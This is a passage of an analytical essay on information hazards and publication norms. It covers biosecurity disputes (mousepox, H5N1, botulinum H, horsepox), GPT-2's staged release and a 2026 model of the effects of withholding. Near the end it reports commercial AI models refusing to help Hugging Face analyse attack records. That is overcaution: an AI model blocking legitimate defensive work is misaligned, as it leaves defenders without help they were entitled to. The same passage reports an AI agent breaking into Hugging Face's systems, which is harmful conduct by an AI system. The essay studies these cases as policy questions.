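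Crawford, Adamson and Ladish also argue against secrecy in *Bioinfohazards*. They complain that people can end a discussion by saying "Info hazard!" without giving reasons, since the reasons might be hazardous too. Dangerous work may then continue because nobody outside hears of it. In the early 1970s, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory told other students about a planned experiment with a tumour virus, and a scientist who heard of it warned Berg about risks that the laboratory had not fully considered. Strict secrecy about unfinished work would have prevented that warning.

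### Three disputes over publication

In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that someone might use the finding to make vaccine-resistant smallpox. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Other scientists at the researchers' institution thought the result was predictable and that the team should not have attempted the work. Some experts later credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough.

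The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch team had made the virus contagious among mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against publishing their papers. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls. Both papers still appeared in 2012, and later policies called for some proposals to be vetted before they were funded.

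Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. The World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases since 2003. Opponents feared that the published sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging strain. Gregory Lewis and colleagues consider this dispute largely unresolved.

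In the third case, by contrast, researchers withheld information. Two papers in 2013 described a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. The researchers asked to publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of groups that could develop one. When other laboratories received the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The toxin resembled a hybrid of known types, and an existing antitoxin worked against it.

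This is good evidence that withholding can slow defenders and shield a mistake from scrutiny. The researchers withheld the sequence because of a claim that other scientists could not check without access. In a commentary that Gregory Lewis and colleagues quote, the microbiologist Paul Keim called it unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". However, sharing the bacterium with other laboratories exposed the error, which suggests that limited access can sometimes provide the necessary check.

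### Three recommendations

Gregory Lewis and colleagues recommend trying to foresee hazards before research starts. The H5N1 dispute shows why. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference when officials began to consider what to withhold. If the mousepox result was as predictable as some colleagues thought, a reviewer could have raised the problem at the planning stage.

Gregory Lewis and colleagues offer some rules of thumb for spotting hazardous information. Information is especially hazardous if it adds substantially to what is already available. Where an attack would require several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover deserves the most protection, and any single piece is less dangerous while many others are missing. Information is more worrying if it can substitute for scarce money or equipment, or if it will become easier to use when a technique gets cheaper.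 Uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a severe danger is worse than overestimating it. In the case of botulinum toxin H, however, caution kept other scientists from resolving the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues therefore place a high value on information that clarifies how great a hazard is.

They next recommend describing how, and how much, a finding would help both good and bad actors. For botulinum toxin H, the worst plausible result was a new weapon of terror, and an attacker would still have needed considerable skill to turn a sequence into a weapon. Wider access could have led to a faster risk assessment, so at least limited disclosure looks justified. For mousepox, the worst case was the release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, which could threaten civilization. The finding also gave an attacker more of what they would need, so the benefit of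 "raising the alarm" had to be greater to justify publication.

Finally, Gregory Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. This is difficult with H5N1 because the virus can also cause natural outbreaks. Publishing the mutations helps a deliberate attacker, but withholding them makes natural outbreaks harder to monitor. A compromise would be to share the details only with verified recipients, such as surveillance laboratories. Authors can also avoid pointing out possible misuses, or write in jargon that only specialists readily understand. Lewis and colleagues admit that such measures have drawbacks and may work less well as science becomes more accessible.

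### Was horsepox a case of the curse?

Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before it was eradicated in 1980. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta assembled horsepox from DNA fragments bought by mail order. Tonix, an American pharmaceutical company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the resulting paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Yong reports in *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* that several critics had written to journals urging them not to publish.

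A month later Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that should not be done. If each of 100 scientists independently had a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With ten scientists it would be about 10%.

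One of the main disputes is over how many people could use the published information. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) acknowledge that any method for assembling horsepox could be used for smallpox. But they argue that talented scientists did not need their paper, because earlier publications contained the relevant knowledge. They add that the work still requires advanced training and facilities few people have. They had informed the WHO of their interest, obtained institutional approval and commissioned a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. They also hoped the technique would contribute to vaccines and cancer treatments.

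Other experts disagreed about how much the paper increased the risk from smallpox. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that it lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that its benefits did not justify doing so. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, expected such work to remain difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. By contrast, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) describes the protocol as one that many molecular biologists could carry out. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return. He was not a neutral judge, because he had served as the horsepox paper's academic editor (Coyne, 2018, *Horsepox*).

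The model fits the journals' part of the story best. An author can normally submit a rejected paper to another journal, so the most permissive editor decides whether the information is released. But editors reject papers for many reasons, so two rejections do not show that two editors thought publication too dangerous.

The model fits the experiment itself less well. It assumes that several agents with the same aim could have acted and that most judged it unwise. Joshua Lewis and colleagues, who use horsepox as their opening example, say only that other researchers might have refrained. Nobody knows how many teams considered the project and decided against it. Tonix also had a commercial interest, so a mistaken estimate of the public good may not fully explain its decision. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific basis for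 the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. If profit made the project attractive, correcting the company's estimate for the curse would not remove that incentive.

Poor sharing of information played a part. KPBS (2018) reported that Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, would not have wanted to synthesize the virus had he known that a natural sample was available. He had also spent less time on the implications because success seemed unlikely. Talking beforehand with people who knew about the sample might have changed the decision to synthesize the virus, even if no one had settled how dangerous publication would be.

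The public reaction did not create a lasting norm. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that almost nobody seemed to notice.

### Earlier review and limited access

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) argues that the horsepox team could have gained much the same benefits more safely. They could have tested the vaccine without revealing where the virus came from, or demonstrated the technique on a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative. But scientists usually hide their plans for fear that competitors will publish first, so colleagues cannot suggest such changes in time. Esvelt proposes confidential review by experts from several fields before anyone tries to build a virus that can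 infect mammals. His own group consulted widely before describing gene drives, which spread engineered traits through wild populations.

Esvelt also thinks the press coverage was a large part of the hazard. Synthetic biologists already knew that assembling large viruses was possible, but news articles explained the implications to everyone else. In Bostrom's terms, this was mainly an attention hazard. Esvelt therefore discusses dangerous material already online without citing it. This avoids giving readers a convenient guide, but it makes his claim harder to check.

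Esvelt also proposed letting companies use sensitive data without reading it. DNA suppliers would compare encrypted fragments of customers' orders with an encrypted database of hazardous sequences. The check would not reveal customers' trade secrets or the contents of the database. Experts who added a sequence would not see what their colleagues had added. Esvelt estimated that governments could halve the price of screened DNA building blocks for about $500 million a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion that the United States alone spent on biodefence. The synthesis of horsepox led the US government and DNA suppliers to consider stronger screening, according to the 2026 history of American policy.

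Research organizations also need a way to decide which of their own findings to publish. The Meselson Center at RAND, an American policy research organization, set out its procedure in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). The framework adopts Bostrom's definition of information hazards but focuses on a narrower class, "information hazards of concern", which someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. This avoids treating every potentially harmful fact as a candidate for restriction.

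Project leaders complete a short form before approval, typically in under 30 minutes. It covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. A longer form is due within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint. The team repeats both before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

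In the longer form, the team also rates likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5. These scores place the project in a grid, which the centre's leadership weighs together with the team's written answers. In RAND's example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 may continue, but the centre should publish its results without the methods or sensitive data. Higher scores can lead to stronger restrictions or, rarely, a halt. RAND warns that this scoring is crude for very unlikely disasters. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same band, although for an event that would kill ten million people, the expected deaths would be 1,000 and 100,000 respectively. RAND advises reviewers to calculate such cases separately.

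Outside experts can join a review board for difficult cases, but the centre's leadership decides whether to convene it and has the final say. The board gives the centre a second opinion, but it cannot stop a more permissive institution from publishing the same finding. Limited sharing is also risky. One member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with those who need to know.

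## Use in AI: publication norms and the staged release of GPT-2

One institution's review board has even less control in AI, because a competent group with enough computing power can often rebuild a model from the paper that describes it. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expected openness to do good in the short and medium term by speeding up useful applications and spreading them widely. In the longer term, he thought, sharing code and scientific results might make the race to build advanced AI closer and make it harder for the leader to pause for safety.

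In 2018, 26 researchers from FHI, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organizations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, states and others might exploit AI. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, lists its main recommendations, including that researchers should let possible misuse influence their priorities and norms, and that they should borrow good practice from fields with more experience, such as computer security.

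The report's lead author, Miles Brundage, moved from FHI to OpenAI and, according to Howard, was heavily involved in the GPT-2 decision. OpenAI also thanked Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on AI governance, for comments on a draft of the announcement. FHI was therefore connected to the decision through these people and the 2018 report. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-2 mention neither "Information Hazards" nor "The Unilateralist's Curse", and refer instead to debates in biotechnology and computer security.

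Commentators applied FHI's terms to AI releases. For example, the LessWrong post *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* suggests that a later model may be a case study in the unilateralist's curse. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, trained the model on 3.3 million threads from a notoriously toxic message board and then let it post there.

### Four releases in nine months

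OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening line, it could continue coherently for a page or more. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

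OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It published a paper, some code and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that others could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

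In May OpenAI named its approach *staged release*: it would publish larger versions over time and look for misuse in between.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Early findings from research partners and a legal agreement for sharing models |
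| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version partly because it believed many others could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two larger models privately with researchers in AI and security. By August OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas worked on detection.

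The partners' results gave some support to the original fears. In one Cornell group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

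Larger versions of GPT-2 scored only somewhat higher for credibility. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which was still not accurate enough to use alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 1% of the texts on a website came from GPT-2, people would have written about 84% of the flagged texts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

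OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model in November, although it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. This finding was limited because OpenAI could watch public forums, where amateurs talk, but had no comparable view of skilled groups working for states. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also could not observe what people would have done with the full model in February.

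### The case for earlier release

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected within weeks of the announcement. It said OpenAI had listed general risks without anything like a rigorous assessment, and had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing it to academics. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, and outside experts could not check them. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had created an attention hazard while trying to contain a different hazard.

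EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its policy as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publishes. With GPT-2, no company could issue a fix, because the weakness was the public's willingness to believe what it reads. OpenAI had promised to discuss its policy again in six months but had set no release date.

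OpenAI's later conduct answers part of this criticism. It gave some academics access from May, published its partners' findings and released everything but the original training data and code within nine months. The complaint about the analogy still holds, since nobody had fixed anything by November. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, defends the policy and argues that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider how people might misuse the models they release.

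Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, tried to work out whom the policy would stop. Training the model in a month would require renting about 80 graphics processors for roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double the cost. Howard concluded that withholding the model would delay others by at least a couple of months, which he welcomed, but would mostly exclude small organizations. He most feared foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, which could easily afford $100,000, while the people best placed to resist such campaigns often could not.

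Howard also argued that, in the history of technology, showing that something is possible often matters more than solving the engineering problem. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard, and OpenAI had already released the idea by publishing its paper and samples, which limited what any withholding could achieve. Howard ended undecided, since he thought release would bring malicious use sooner but withholding would leave fewer defences and less public understanding.

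### The copies as a test of the curse

Shevlane notes in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on the governance of AI research, that staged release depends on coordination. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face had decided not to release the large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model.

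Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly ended this restraint. He had free use of Google's AI chips and spent about 200 hours and €600–800 making a copy of GPT-2. In June 2019, in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him "a convincing reason not to". According to CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, he had meant to defy OpenAI's strategy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

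Leahy's copy also turned out to be poor. In the *Addendum* to his decision, he compared it with OpenAI's model on three tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. OpenAI's model scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, but mostly as a symbolic act. He expected that somebody would one day build a dangerous copy, and he wanted researchers to be in the habit of cooperating by then.

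Between OpenAI's August and November releases, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 so that others could build on it. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's delay relied on such models being hard to replicate. They disputed this in the post's subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

Brown's release resembles the unilateralist's curse in that several groups could act, most held back, and one group's decision settled the outcome for all of them. It counts as an instance of the curse only if it did more harm than good, and nobody has shown that it did. If it was harmful, with *V\** = −1 as in the earlier examples, and six groups judged it independently, the chance that at least one would release is 1 − 0.841^6, or about 65%, which is consistent with what happened.

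Suppose instead that release was clearly beneficial, with *V\** = +1. Six independent groups would then all hold back only about once in 60,000 cases, yet every group OpenAI had spoken with was still holding back in August. Either most of them thought release was unwise on its merits, or their judgments were not independent. The second explanation has direct support, since all of them had read the same warning from OpenAI and some had explicitly copied its policy. Groups that disagreed may also have been less likely to contact OpenAI, and companies have commercial reasons to keep a model to themselves.

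The basic model also assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, which was not true here. Leahy's weak copy would have changed little, and Brown's came out when a model half the size was already public. An early release also matters more than a late one, but the basic model does not include timing.

It is not obvious who the unilateralist was. For the groups with copies of GPT-2, following the principle of conformity meant waiting for OpenAI. But one way to conform is to defer to existing custom, and language researchers usually published their models in full, as Google had done with BERT a few months earlier. By that standard, OpenAI was the unilateralist. EFF called OpenAI's choice a "unilateral decision" that endangered open publication, a complaint about what Bostrom calls a norm hazard. It is unclear how to apply the principle when a field's most cautious member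 departs from its custom.

If the true harm was small, restraint mainly wasted researchers' time and money. OpenAI released the full model 264 days after announcing it, and several groups spent that period rebuilding it. Brown's work had a lasting benefit, because its students replaced the withheld data with OpenWebText, a public dataset that was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

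The benefits of restraint depend less on whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Leahy's change of mind is perhaps the best evidence for Clark's view, because it shows that someone able to act alone may listen to reasons. But a practice run does harm if the public remembers it as a false alarm and discounts the next warning.

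In 2024, Clark compared the decision to investing, where a person can be right about what will happen and wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### Norms for publishing AI research

EFF's objection to the security analogy raises the general question of whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, which Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined in their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to every user. They argue against assuming the same of AI research, where attackers may exploit people or institutions that are slow to change.

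Their answer depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can absorb it and put a remedy in place. A government could have built its own copy of GPT-2, so it gained little from publication. But spammers without the skill to do so stood to gain more, and defenders had no remedy ready.

In 2019, Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya divided the choice between openness and secrecy into separate decisions about what to release, when to release it and who should receive it. OpenAI used all three with GPT-2. It published the paper without the data, released the models on four dates and gave its partners early access under a legal agreement. Critics who wanted "the model released" were sometimes asking for different things, and EFF's minimum request, full access for academics, concerned only who should receive the model.

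OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and civil-society groups, on a publication norms project that began in June 2019. In its voluntary 2021 recommendations, the Partnership asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work in their papers. It asked research leaders to review those harms early and to praise staff who point them out. It also asked conferences and journals to consider the harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for the riskiest papers.

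Some AI safety organizations have adopted stricter rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. Conjecture, a company that Leahy later co-founded, published an infohazard policy in 2022 that sorts projects into secret, private and public. Such rules can prevent careless leaks, but they cut researchers off from outside criticism, the drawback that Kantrowitz stressed.

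### Whom a delay holds back

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns Howard's worry that withholding stops the wrong people into a mathematical model. In it, a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model must choose how to release it. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, such as a model they train themselves or a foreign one.

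Let λ_S be the rate at which the adversaries find an adequate substitute and λ_D the rate for defenders, so that their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Let ρ be a discount rate, which gives later years less weight. The discounted time that group *i* can expect to spend with the capability is

A_i = λ_i / [ρ(λ_i + ρ)]

Discounted access rises with λ_i. Under restriction, adversaries therefore get more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D, that is, when adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative baseline, with ρ = 0.35, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Discounted access is about 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86 years.

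Closing the gap does not make release the better choice, because adversaries also gain access and may benefit more from it. Suppose adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to them. After one year, release has added about 0.68 units of capability (5e^−2) for adversaries and about 0.61 (e^−0.5) for defenders.

The condition also leaves out opportunists, who would misuse a free model but would never look for a substitute, so almost all of their capability would come from the release. With open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and run, a developer who discovers a serious danger cannot recall the copies.

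In Commey's baseline, these considerations outweigh the main condition. Adversaries are faster than defenders, but the best policy is still to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, and permanent restriction is third. The inputs are assumptions, and changing them can change the ranking. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, permanent restriction is best in 18% of cases, but this share falls to 8% when Commey narrows the input ranges and rises to 32% when he widens them.

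A head start for defenders helps only if they use it in time. If they put protection in place at rate μ during a window of τ years, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^−(μ + λ_S)τ]

With slow defenders (μ = 0.5), fast adversaries (λ_S = 4) and a one-year window, this is only 11%, and even an unlimited window would not raise it above 1/9 (about 11.1%). OpenAI's partnerships gave selected researchers a head start of this kind. The partnerships produced useful studies but little protection that was already in use, and OpenAI released its best detector at the same time as the full model.

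Developers of open-weight models now seldom wait as long as OpenAI did. Commey contrasts GPT-2's 264-day wait with the releases of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss, whose developers published the weights on the day they announced the models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized processors, so many people who are allowed to download it cannot run it.

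Another case from that month shows how restriction can hold back defenders. An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Commey treats this as one incident and does not infer how often such refusals happen.

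The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that, in its tests of hacking ability, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a laboratory that withheld a leading closed model for as long as OpenAI withheld GPT-2 could expect a comparable open-weight model to appear first. But the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular adversary or defender needs to obtain a working substitute, and Commey lists both of those times as still unmeasured.
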